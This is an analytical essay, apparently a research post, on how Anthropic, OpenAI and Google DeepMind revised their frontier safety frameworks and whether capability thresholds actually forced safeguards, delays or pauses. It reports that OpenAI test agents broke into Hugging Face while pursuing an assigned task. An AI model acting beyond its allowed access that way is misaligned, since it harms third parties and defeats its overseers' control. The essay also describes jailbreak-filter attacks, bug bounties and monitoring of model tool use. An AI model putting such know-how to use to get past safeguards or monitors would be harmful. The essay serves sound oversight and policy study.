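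In version 2.1, Anthropic also dropped its 2023 promise to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The promise had covered both the capability levels and "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to give notice before a model reached those levels. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds at each upgrade. Seven weeks later, it launched Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections.

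Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of that launch, pointed out the missing definition. An Anthropic spokesperson told the publication that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and cited the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the warning tests were still absent.

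Anthropic was right that it had reorganised the levels in October 2024, but according to its own changelog, it dropped the promise in March 2025. The summary of version 2.1 on Anthropic's policy page describes the new commitment but not the promise it replaced, so readers had to open the full document to learn that Anthropic had dropped it.

Staff could have kept the promise to define ASL-4 by writing something down, but the definition might have committed Anthropic to a lot of difficult work, because it would have made public what the company had to build next. Karnofsky later described the ASL-4 goals as "daunting and abstract" and wrote that work towards them lacked the urgency of the work on ASL-3. This suggests that Anthropic dropped the promise at least partly because it had no achievable definition to offer, though its stated reason about discrete levels may also have been sincere.

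### The insider footnote

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. A footnote had excluded only the most capable employees working for a foreign state, and Anthropic changed it to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Greenblatt wrote that the new exclusion covered every employee with some access to "systems that process model weights", and that outsiders couldn't tell how many people that was.

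Anthropic gave a reason for each threshold that used the standard. For biological weapons, it feared that many people would get an unprotected model, and thought this more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Employees added little to that risk because few of them could steal the weights. For AI R&D-4, it repeated that the danger did not generally depend on theft.

Greenblatt found neither reason convincing. Thieves might steal a model for other purposes, and it could then spread widely and reach people seeking weapons. Criminal hackers also commonly break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a system that can't withstand an insider may not withstand them either. ASL-3 security also had to suffice for every model up to the next threshold, including models far more capable than Opus 4.

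His more serious concern was that Anthropic might have been out of compliance. He asked why it would change the standard that week if its security already met the old one. He suggested some innocent explanations. Anthropic might have had temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep, or a late security review might have found a gap that Anthropic covered until the amendment. It might also have decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 only after the amendment, though he thought that would have left little time to spare.

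The policy already committed Anthropic to reducing interim risk to acceptable levels if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately. Using that provision would have required Anthropic to tell the public that part of the standard was unfinished, and amending the footnote made this unnecessary.

Karnofsky's February 2026 post contains evidence that Greenblatt didn't have. He says people at Anthropic disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard meant. Some thought it required protecting the weights from skilled technical staff with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover such staff. He believes Anthropic probably met the easier interpretation even without its most prominent new security measure, limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

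If he is right, Anthropic chose the reading it already met over one it probably couldn't meet before launch. Among the revisions up to that point, this is the clearest case of the company changing a requirement to match what it already did. The other reading would have been burdensome to meet. In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, one participant gave examples of what strong protection against insiders can involve, such as having a randomly chosen colleague check all the code and commands whenever someone works directly with the weights.

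The change may still have been sensible. Greenblatt thought there was a defensible case for the lower standard for the biology threshold. He also thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed a comparable threshold, and had much weaker protections. But even a reasonable standard can require little beyond what a company already planned, and if the company settles on it in the week before launch, outsiders have little reason to think it would have delayed the launch to meet a stricter one.

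### The end of the pause commitment

The commitment to delay until safeguards were adequate always had an escape clause, which GovAI traces through the earlier versions. In 2023 the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, 16 months before withdrawing the commitment, Anthropic made it much easier to escape. Anthropic could now consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have had to make the case for regulation to the US government.

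In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. If it paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay under two conditions. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay to match competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk. Karnofsky regards these clauses as signals of intent and expects both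 their benefits and their drawbacks to be small, partly because a company rarely knows enough about its rivals to apply them.

His main argument for the change is that the old commitment put pressure on Anthropic's judgement. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models reaching AI R&D-5, or the threshold for helping state weapons programmes, within two years. He saw no way to achieve the required security in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold would therefore have badly damaged the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to call the safeguards good enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

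Karnofsky led the rewrite, so he had a reason to emphasise the harm the old policy did, but his admission is more credible because it embarrasses his employer. It partly weakens the critics' case. Thresholds that were easy to meet would not have created such pressure, so the upper thresholds evidently required much more than Anthropic planned to do. But the admission also partly supports the critics, because a company that can relieve the pressure by finding its models slightly less capable, or by editing the policy, may never be forced to delay by such a threshold.

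On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published its decision that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but warned that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, on 24 February, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold. The remaining threshold for AI research was a model that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". GovAI identifies this as Anthropic's earlier working definition of AI R&D-5, so the threshold had gone up a full level.

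Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy added a category for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. A model may well qualify for it before it could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic promises to describe these systems' capabilities, its monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports. The old affirmative case required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, but in a Risk Report it may conclude that the risk is high and that the benefits justify it.

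GovAI's reviewers were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred that it withdraw the commitment honestly rather than pause and fall behind, or keep the commitment and use the escape clause. Using the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance. He still considers the change a broken promise that people had relied on, and thinks it will make later agreements between companies and governments harder to reach.

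### Commitments written from plans

Version 3.0 comes close to making the company's commitments coincide with its plans by design. Its table of thresholds has one column headed "our plan as a company" and another for industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic describes the company plans as "those which we expect to achieve regardless of what any other company does". They include:

- for known chemical and biological weapons, maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections, which were already running
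- for novel weapons, applying protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and advising policymakers on early detection
- for automated AI research, a set of projects in security, monitoring and testing, most of them taken from the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic put the standards it could not promise to meet alone in the industry column. For novel weapons and automated research, these standards would probably require level 4 on RAND's scale, which is meant to stop most state hackers. Anthropic had rejected making ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to satisfy, and it kept the demanding standards in its published policy. But it no longer promises to meet them, so its own obligations are much the same as if it had written easier ones.

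The two columns are still better for outsiders than a quietly weakened ASL-4. Anthropic must discuss in its Risk Reports whether it thinks it has crossed a threshold and whether it meets the recommended standard, so readers can see the gap between what it does and what it says would be safe. The policy does not require Anthropic to wait until that gap closes.

Commitments drawn from existing plans can still be hard to meet. Karnofsky says staff asked, for each Roadmap goal, who would have to be involved and whether those people thought it was doable. One goal was to find jailbreaks in the weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounties combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had only "moderate confidence" of achieving this when it set the goal in February, with a target date of 1 January 2027. It finished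 on 6 October 2026. By April it had also started the security research projects on the same list, though it has yet to report completing them. The policy attaches both measures to the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic had finished one and started the other before it declared that threshold met.

### Redefining automated AI research

Anthropic changed the wording of that threshold twice in 2026. In version 3.0, "two years of progress in one" could mean either that AI capabilities had to improve twice as fast or that researchers had to become twice as productive. Version 3.1 specified the first meaning, which is harder to satisfy. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, so effective scale grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold (9 × 9) in two. Progress has doubled if effective scale grows 81-fold in a single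 year. A company could double its researchers' output and still fall well short, because researchers also need computing power and time for experiments.

Version 3.4, on 8 July, excluded cases where AI tools only keep progress at its usual pace when it would otherwise have slowed. AI might be contributing enormously in such cases, but Anthropic decided that they would not count because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate might simply continue. The current text also compares the new pace with the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed significantly.

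In both cases Anthropic resolved an ambiguity by choosing the reading that is harder for its models to meet. Anthropic wrote on its policy page that the April revision did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the changelog lists "some substantive changes" to the threshold. Its reasons are coherent, and a threshold for dramatic acceleration probably should require actual acceleration. But the July revision came at a sensitive time. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR later reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report with access to the confidential version. METR calculated from Anthropic's own figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, one week after the revision. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic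 had not crossed it.

If Anthropic had wanted to stay below the threshold, it could have revised the definition again that autumn. METR published a longer investigation on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and believed AI caused most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

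This is the strongest evidence against the idea that Anthropic would keep redefining a threshold to avoid reaching it. It also fits Karnofsky's prediction that honest assessments would become easier once their consequences were less severe. Other explanations are possible, because METR had just published its findings and companies can be sued over misleading statements in a share prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

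The declaration came almost nine months after Anthropic dropped the most demanding requirement. Under version 2.2, a model at AI R&D-5 would have needed at least the level of security that Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve without pausing. Under version 3.4, meeting the successor threshold commits the company to its own plan and, in some circumstances, to outside review. It is unclear whether the review applies here. It is required when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold, but the declaration concerned expected models, and Anthropic judged that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not crossed it.

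### Which way version 3.3 moved

The revision of 26 May 2026 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model now meets it if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare experts whose scarcity is currently the main obstacle to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team could use such a model for everything that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The old version focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks changes in company documents.

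Requiring a model to replace a specialist rather than assist a team raised the threshold. But counting well-resourced teams would lower it, because they need less help from a model than moderately resourced ones. Whether the threshold rose or fell overall could depend on details such as how severe the weapon's effects had to be, which ConductAtlas may leave out because it paraphrases the old threshold instead of quoting it in full.

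In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the change a clarification and wrote that its past arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also show that the model had not crossed the new one. That would be true whether the threshold had stayed the same or risen, since a model below a lower threshold is also below a higher one. To show that the revision did not loosen the threshold, Anthropic would have to argue that any model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one.

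Two weeks later, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the revised threshold, although it wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That might have met the earlier wording, about assisting teams, but it falls short of replacing a specialist, as the new wording requires. A critic could reasonably ask Anthropic to assess Mythos 5 against the earlier wording too. Without that assessment, the timing is weak evidence that the company moved the threshold to keep the model below it. Anthropic also had less to gain from moving the threshold than it would have had a year earlier, because crossing it now called for wider use of protections like those it already had, but not a pause.

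### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. The new version removed the two lowest grades and stopped tracking persuasion as a risk area. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, among other conditions. Anthropic had broadened its escape clause in a similar way six months earlier.

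In 2026, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical, its highest threshold, under the existing text, although it had promised a revision two weeks earlier. Anthropic, by contrast, removed the strictest consequences before declaring a crossing. OpenAI still appeared to be using version 2 in November.

Google DeepMind's main revisions, in 2025 and 2026, added requirements, partly because its first framework had so few. But its current framework allows it to move an alert threshold in some cases, and to accept weaker security when comparable models from other developers also have weaker security. All three companies can now relax their own requirements in response to what competitors do, so a threshold can constrain them less without further edits to the framework.

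### Revision as learning

The standard defence of these changes is that the frameworks were always meant to improve with experience. Karnofsky made this argument in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (December 2024), well before version 3.0. He compared early if-then commitments to the first release of a software product, which a company puts out in a rough state and then repairs. He argued that waiting for mature research could take decades, and AI would keep advancing in the meantime. He wanted critics to focus less on weak justifications and more on how often companies revised their frameworks, and whether they listed their open questions and eventually resolved them.

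Learning should sometimes make rules stricter, and Anthropic did tighten several. Apart from the new rule about doubt, it added thresholds for AI research and state weapons programmes, extended its risk reporting to some models used only inside the company, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. Most of these changes added paperwork or oversight, or concerned capabilities that no model yet had. The main exception is the rule about doubt, which helped put costly filters on a model that customers were waiting for. The rules Anthropic loosened were mostly ones that could have delayed a model or required much stronger security.

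It also matters what the company learned before revising a rule. When Anthropic dropped the autonomy trigger and narrowed the insider footnote, it argued that the danger was smaller than the old rule assumed, which outsiders can dispute on the evidence. Its case for ending the pause commitment was that safeguards were harder to build than it had hoped, governments were not going to help soon, and the evidence of danger would stay ambiguous for a long time. Those findings make the requirement harder for one company to keep, but they don't make a model with stolen weights less dangerous. Revising a requirement for that reason moves it towards what the company was willing to do.

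The record is mixed by Karnofsky's own standard. Anthropic has revised its policy often and has usually explained the changes publicly. It also began work on version 3.0 a year in advance, which suggests the revision was not a last-minute evasion. But the largest question it left open in 2023 was what ASL-4 would require, and it answered by replacing the planned list of controls with a recommendation that developers make a strong argument for safety.

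The next revision may be more informative. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, says the company is considering an update meant to preserve human control over how it develops its most advanced models. Anthropic has declared its threshold for automated research met, so any safeguard it adds there would apply immediately to work it is already doing.

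## Whether the threshold itself produced the safeguard plans

Anthropic published its ASL-3 threshold in September 2023 and activated its stronger filters in May 2025. By then the company had teams, working code and a schedule, but it might never have had them without the threshold.

Defenders of the frameworks can argue that Anthropic planned the filters because of the threshold. Anthropic had planned its safeguards by the time of the activation, but on this view it would not have delivered them without the threshold. Similarly, a student who starts revising in January for a June exam learns the material because of the exam, even if the school cancels it the night before. If the defenders are right, the critics' second premise is false and the trouble-free activation was a success. Smooth launches can't settle this, since both sides expect them. It would help to know why people at Anthropic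 did the work, which some of them have described publicly.

### Karnofsky's account of the filters

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic made its models harder to jailbreak than it would have without "something very much like the RSP". He is talking only about the uses that its strongest filters target, mainly helping novices with chemical and biological weapons. Direct claims about what would have happened otherwise are rare in this debate, and he also describes how he thinks the effect came about.

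Karnofsky says researchers chose to work on Constitutional Classifiers, the filters behind the ASL-3 protections, largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. In a footnote to their January 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues similarly described the research as part of Anthropic's commitments under the policy. They wrote this four months before Anthropic activated the protections and a year before Karnofsky defended the policy's record.

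Karnofsky gives at least as much credit to coordination between departments. After researchers develop a filter, engineers have to build it into the systems that run the model, and rebuild it as those systems change. Other staff have to make it cheap to run, and someone has to answer the customers whose legitimate requests it blocks. The cloud companies that resell Claude have to run the same filters, or attackers will use Claude through them. The people who do this work have different managers and other urgent tasks, and they disagree about what is dangerous. He thinks that without a common goal, some of them would have made the filters a priority and others wouldn't, which would have left the models easy to jailbreak. The policy stated the goal, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, met regularly with the departments to keep them working towards it.

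Exemptions show why the filters needed continuing attention. A vaccine company may have good reasons to ask questions that the filters block. Anthropic lets such customers bypass some of the filters after checking that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the rules in the past. It continues to monitor them and can turn the filters back on. Each exemption satisfies a customer but slightly weakens the protection, so a company that judged every request separately could end up with many gaps in its filters.

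When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it published a report explaining why it believed its safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says the company learned where its defences were weakest by gathering the information in one place. Later, when staff considered granting an exemption or changing a filter, someone would often point out that they'd have to explain the change in the next update. They could still make the change if they were willing to defend it in public. Anthropic also found the report useful internally and based its regular Risk Reports on it. An outsider who looked only at whether the threshold delayed the launch would miss the report's influence, because it began after the launch.

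### An account from a year earlier

Nick Joseph, an Anthropic cofounder who leads its model training, described a similar effect in a May 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said the policy put the safety teams "under the same pressure as our product teams". Once a model reached ASL-3, Anthropic could not earn money from it until the company could deploy it safely. He liked that the policy judged the safety teams by their results rather than by the company's spending or their effort.

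Joseph was promoting the policy, and he said that designing it was not his job. But he was speaking a year before the activation, when he couldn't have known how well the filters would work. In the same month, Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* described threat-modelling staff working with the teams developing ASL-3 controls to make sure the controls addressed the right risks. So Anthropic had people working specifically towards ASL-3 three months before it announced the bug bounty for its new filters. The ASL-3 label alone doesn't prove that the policy caused the work, because a company can attach a policy's name to a project it would have started anyway.

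Joseph and Karnofsky differ on why the policy was effective. Joseph emphasised that it could block a launch. Karnofsky thinks it worked mostly because everyone at the company knew its leaders had publicly committed to the goal. Anyone who put the goal at risk would meet resistance, and failure would mean public embarrassment, annoyed executives and worse performance reviews. He concedes that possibly having to stop training is a stronger incentive, but expects the more specific and realistic goals in version 3.0 to make up for losing that incentive.

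If Joseph is right, Anthropic gave up the most effective part of the policy when it dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic has since reached its public goal for finding jailbreaks almost three months early, which fits Karnofsky's view. But the team responsible built on work done under the old policy, so the result is weak evidence about whether a public goal alone could have started such work.

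Karnofsky's view also implies that the capability threshold mattered less than the public goal attached to it. A promise to have strong filters by mid-2025 might have produced much the same work. But the threshold tied the deadline to how dangerous the models were, so the filters would have been due sooner if the models had improved faster. A fixed date could then have come too late.

### What the filters cost

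The early filters used a lot of computing and refused many legitimate requests. If they had done little of either, Anthropic would hardly have needed a policy to make it adopt them. The first two rows of the table come from Sharma and colleagues, and the last three from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 paper by a partly different team.

| Version | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
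|---|---|---|
| Prototype that outsiders attacked | About 44% | Higher than the next version's |
| Improved version for chemical weapons | 0.38 percentage points more than without filters | 23.7% on top of running the model |
| "Last generation" in the 2026 paper | 0.073% | 100, the baseline for the next two rows |
| First redesign | 0.038% | 150 |
| Production version | 0.05% | 3.5 |

The 0.38-point figure is for a filter that covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the same improvements to the prototype's wider set of weapons topics, the filter refused about 1.74% of traffic.

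A computing overhead of 23.7% is a serious expense for a company that sells access to models, because it applies to every request and so grows with sales. In the 2026 paper, the researchers wrote that these refusals and computing costs had made the original system less practical. Anthropic's leaders called the overall cost of ASL-3 reasonable. Both assessments can be true, because a company can afford a safeguard that its engineers find impractical.

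The first redesign, which checks each answer together with its request, made the filters harder to fool but 50% more expensive to run. The production version reduces this cost by checking in two stages. While the model writes, a test called a linear probe reads signals the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second language model for closer inspection. The whole system costs about 1/29 as much to run as the last generation. But the paper measures this saving against other filters, not against the model itself, so we can't combine it with the 23.7% to get a current overhead.

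Sharma and colleagues estimate that outsiders spent about 4,720 hours attacking the prototype, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid them only $95,000 in total, or roughly $20 an hour. Attackers spent about 1,736 more hours on the production version.

Staff time probably mattered more. The 2025 paper has about 40 authors, most of them at Anthropic. In May 2024, Joseph named people and time as the company's main bottlenecks. Karnofsky describes the classifier project as relatively quick, though he isn't sure it was the best use of the researchers' time or that the wider push against jailbreaks was worth the effort.

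These costs show that Anthropic needed some reason to build the filters, but not that the threshold was the reason. Today's filters are also a poor guide to the policy's effect. A company might well keep filters this cheap without any policy, but these became cheap only after Anthropic had paid for the expensive versions.

### A mixed record on security

Karnofsky is less positive about the policy's effect on security. He thinks it led Anthropic to build security capacity faster, focus on protecting model weights, and work much harder to limit how fast data can leave its systems. He considers the extra capacity good and the other two effects mixed.

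The limits on outgoing data work because model weights are very large files. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief who can copy 100 megabytes a second needs less than three hours, but one who can copy only 100 kilobytes a second needs almost four months, which gives the company far longer to notice. Anthropic wrote that building these limits also forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, and that this helped it detect attacks. Karnofsky thinks the limits were a reasonable bet but accepts that people could fairly disagree.

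He worries that this focus led Anthropic to invest too little in what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, small improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. Thieves can do great harm without taking the weights, for example by stealing customer data. If he is right, the policy changed what Anthropic did but may have moved some of its effort to less useful work.

Staff also disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated insiders. A threshold is a poor way to force planning if some staff think they have already met the standard and others think they never can.

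Other evidence suggests that Anthropic would have done part of the security work anyway. One prominent ASL-3 measure requires employees to give a reason and get a second person's approval before accessing the model weights. Anthropic had discussed this control publicly in July 2023, two months before it published the policy. Anthropic says many of the other new controls were standard practice at security-conscious companies. It also held several common security certifications, which large business customers often demand from suppliers. Of the new controls, the limits on outgoing data are the most likely to have resulted from the threshold, since Anthropic describes them as unusual and experimental.

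### Why a target within reach can still be binding

Karnofsky concludes from these cases that the best forcing function is a target that is ambitious but achievable. An easy target changes nothing, and when a target is impossible, staff gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline moves. He thinks the ASL-4 goals were impossible in this way. He compares this to running, where trying to beat your own record will probably make you faster than trying to beat the world record. Anthropic has adopted the idea in its current policy, where it describes its Roadmap goals as "ambitious, yet achievable".

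On this view, a developer should set its targets near the limit of what it can do, so the critics mistake a merit for a fault. But what a developer can do with serious effort is different from what it already plans to do. For example, a company left to itself might release a filter that takes an expert 5 hours to break, when its best effort could produce one that takes 40.

| Target | What the company does | Effect of the target |
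|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | Releases the filter it had planned | None, so the target is slack |
| 30 hours | Works harder and releases a 30-hour filter | Adds 25 hours |
| 400 hours | May try and fail, or give up | Hard to predict |

To show that the company's 30-hour target was slack, a critic needs to know about the 5, because showing that the company could meet the target proves only that the target was below 40.

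Achievable targets also have a weakness, because the developer knows its limits much better than outsiders do. It can say that 10 hours would be difficult when it could manage 40, just as a salesperson may understate next year's prospects to get an easier quota.

A record of missed targets would help expose this. If a company says it has a 60% chance of meeting each of ten independent goals, it should meet all ten less than 1% of the time. If it does meet all ten, its goals were probably easier than it claimed. Anthropic has started publishing its confidence in some goals, so outsiders may eventually be able to check this. For now, Anthropic meeting one goal early despite "moderate confidence" is far too little evidence.

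A target within reach also does not necessarily make a model safe. A filter that takes 30 hours to break will not stop attackers willing to spend 100, even if it was the best the company could build. Karnofsky accepts this. He wants to reduce risk as much as possible relative to the harm to the business, because he expects more extreme demands to provoke a backlash or lead staff to follow the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose. Someone who thinks the danger calls for much stronger protection will find this unsatisfying.

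His theory also rests on one company's experience with three sets of goals (for jailbreaks, security and ASL-4), and he developed it after seeing the results.

### How far to trust the testimony

Karnofsky helped to design this kind of policy, led Anthropic's rewrite and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He also has a reason to say that public goals work without a threat to pause, because version 3.0 depends on this being true. But he volunteers a good deal that reflects badly on the policy, including its effect on security and his doubt about whether the jailbreak work was worthwhile, which suggests that he isn't only trying to praise it.

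He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted the policy, so he saw the departments coordinate in the months before the activation but did not see the company set its first priorities under the policy. His testimony is therefore stronger on the coordination than on those priorities. The researchers' own footnote is better evidence about their choice of project, though it is only one sentence.

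We can't observe what Anthropic would have done without its policy, and no division of the company built the same products under different rules. We can still ask whether other motives would have led to the same safeguard work.

Customer demand doesn't explain the filters very well. Few customers choose a chatbot because it resists expert attempts to extract weapons advice, and some are worse off when it refuses legitimate questions about biology. A company trying to please customers would more likely spread its effort over common problems, such as fraud or offensive answers, but Anthropic built its strongest protection for the narrow set of dangers named in its threshold. Anthropic has achieved other goals that needed many departments to cooperate, but Karnofsky also finds this one odd for a business and believes it got such priority because of the policy. Customer demand better explains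 the certifications and much of the ordinary security work.

Fear for its reputation might have led Anthropic to the same narrow set, since a biological attack planned with Claude would be a disaster for the company. OpenAI and Google faced the same danger, but in May 2025 Greenblatt thought they protected comparable models much less well. If he was right, fear for reputation was not enough to produce safeguards like Anthropic's at that time.

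An alternative that is harder to rule out is that Anthropic's staff were simply more worried about biological weapons than their rivals were. That worry could have produced both the policy and the filters, as in von Stein's argument about treaties, and would also explain why Anthropic was ahead. But worried staff don't automatically get the sales, infrastructure and partnership teams to cooperate. Karnofsky thought the filters would have been weak without a shared goal, even at a company with many people worried about these risks. The policy probably increased Anthropic's resistance to jailbreaks, though his testimony doesn't show by how much. The case that it improved security is considerably weaker, because there were already other reasons for much of that work.

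The evidence from OpenAI is harder to interpret. According to the 2026 paper by Sharma and colleagues, OpenAI built a biology filter that also has two stages, a quick check for biological topics followed by a check that takes more compute. OpenAI ran early biology safeguards on o3 before its framework required them. It may have been preparing for its own threshold, as its framework calls for. It may also have copied Anthropic, which had published its method that January, or acted on a concern about biology that it would have had without a framework.

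If OpenAI copied Anthropic, its own threshold could have had no effect on what it did, while Anthropic's policy affected both companies. Anthropic claims some influence of this kind, but the order of events alone can't confirm it. The best evidence would be OpenAI's internal records of who asked for the o3 safeguards and why.

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework named no particular safeguards, so it could not have pushed staff towards a specific filter, as Karnofsky says Anthropic's policy did. If specific requirements lead companies to build protections sooner or make them stronger, Google's should have come later than Anthropic's or been weaker. Greenblatt's view of Google's protections fits that prediction, but Google's much larger size, different products or different priorities could also explain the gap.

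## Delays, restrictions and withheld releases, and whether a threshold required them

The strongest reply to the critics would be a case where a developer delayed or restricted a model against its wishes because a threshold required it. Anthropic's filters aren't such a case, because the company finished them in time for its launch. But developers held back or restricted several other models in 2025 and 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted work on unreleased models. Some of these decisions came soon after a threshold finding. Others had different causes and give some idea of what developers do when no threshold applies.

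### A test for unwanted actions

An action must meet three conditions to count as unwanted. It must do the developer real harm, such as lost sales, idle computers or engineers taken off other work. The framework's text must require it. And it must be something the developer would have avoided without a framework.

The cost of delaying, restricting or withholding a release is usually the easiest thing to establish, but it doesn't show what the developer would have done without a threshold. Suppose an airline finds cracks in the wing of one plane and grounds every other plane of that type for a month. It loses a lot of money, and the aviation authority may have ordered the grounding. But an airline that feared a crash would have grounded the planes without an order. AI developers are often in the same position. A model that can break into banks may cross a threshold, but releasing it carelessly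 may also ruin the company, so the company might have held it back anyway.

The text matters because frameworks also allow voluntary precautions, which a developer might have taken without a framework.

The best public evidence of what a developer would have done without a threshold is the timing of its measures and how they compare with its rivals' measures. A threshold finding probably caused a measure that began the same day and covers only the model in question. If a rival with no such threshold takes the same measure for a similar model, the threshold was probably unnecessary.

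### Astra and the Critical threshold

The best candidate is GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

OpenAI was already dealing with a security failure when it tested Astra. In July 2026, agents in its test environments had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a task OpenAI had set them (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Astra was not involved. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from early tests that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work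 on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical level for Astra on 1 September and released the model two days later. In one assessment, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. OpenAI's posts from August and September give these dates and explain why it held some things back.

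| What OpenAI did | Dates | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Over by 18 August | Mainly the break-in |
| Paused Astra work that failed the new controls | From 7 August, with many workloads still paused on 18 August | Astra might be Critical |
| Monitored everything Astra did with tools | From 7 August | Astra might be Critical |
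| Held back its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Both |
| Delayed parts of Astra's development and release | "Several weeks", up to the September launch | Stronger protections against misuse and unauthorised actions |
| Limited advanced cyber features to a small group | From the September launch | Astra's cyber capabilities |

The threshold probably did not cause OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it must have begun by about 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. Test results were already coming in by then and may have added to the pressure to pause. But *Path to Astra* says the pause came after the break-in and was meant to make the training systems more secure.

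The threshold much more plausibly explains the measures of 7 August. Until then, OpenAI had required its new monitoring only for reinforcement learning and for tests in which a model used tools. That day it extended the requirement to all of Astra's tool use, citing the finding. It gave the same reason for applying its strictest security rules to Astra.

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users could review a flagged action and continue, but the task would stop for software companies using Astra through the API.

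### What the framework required for Astra

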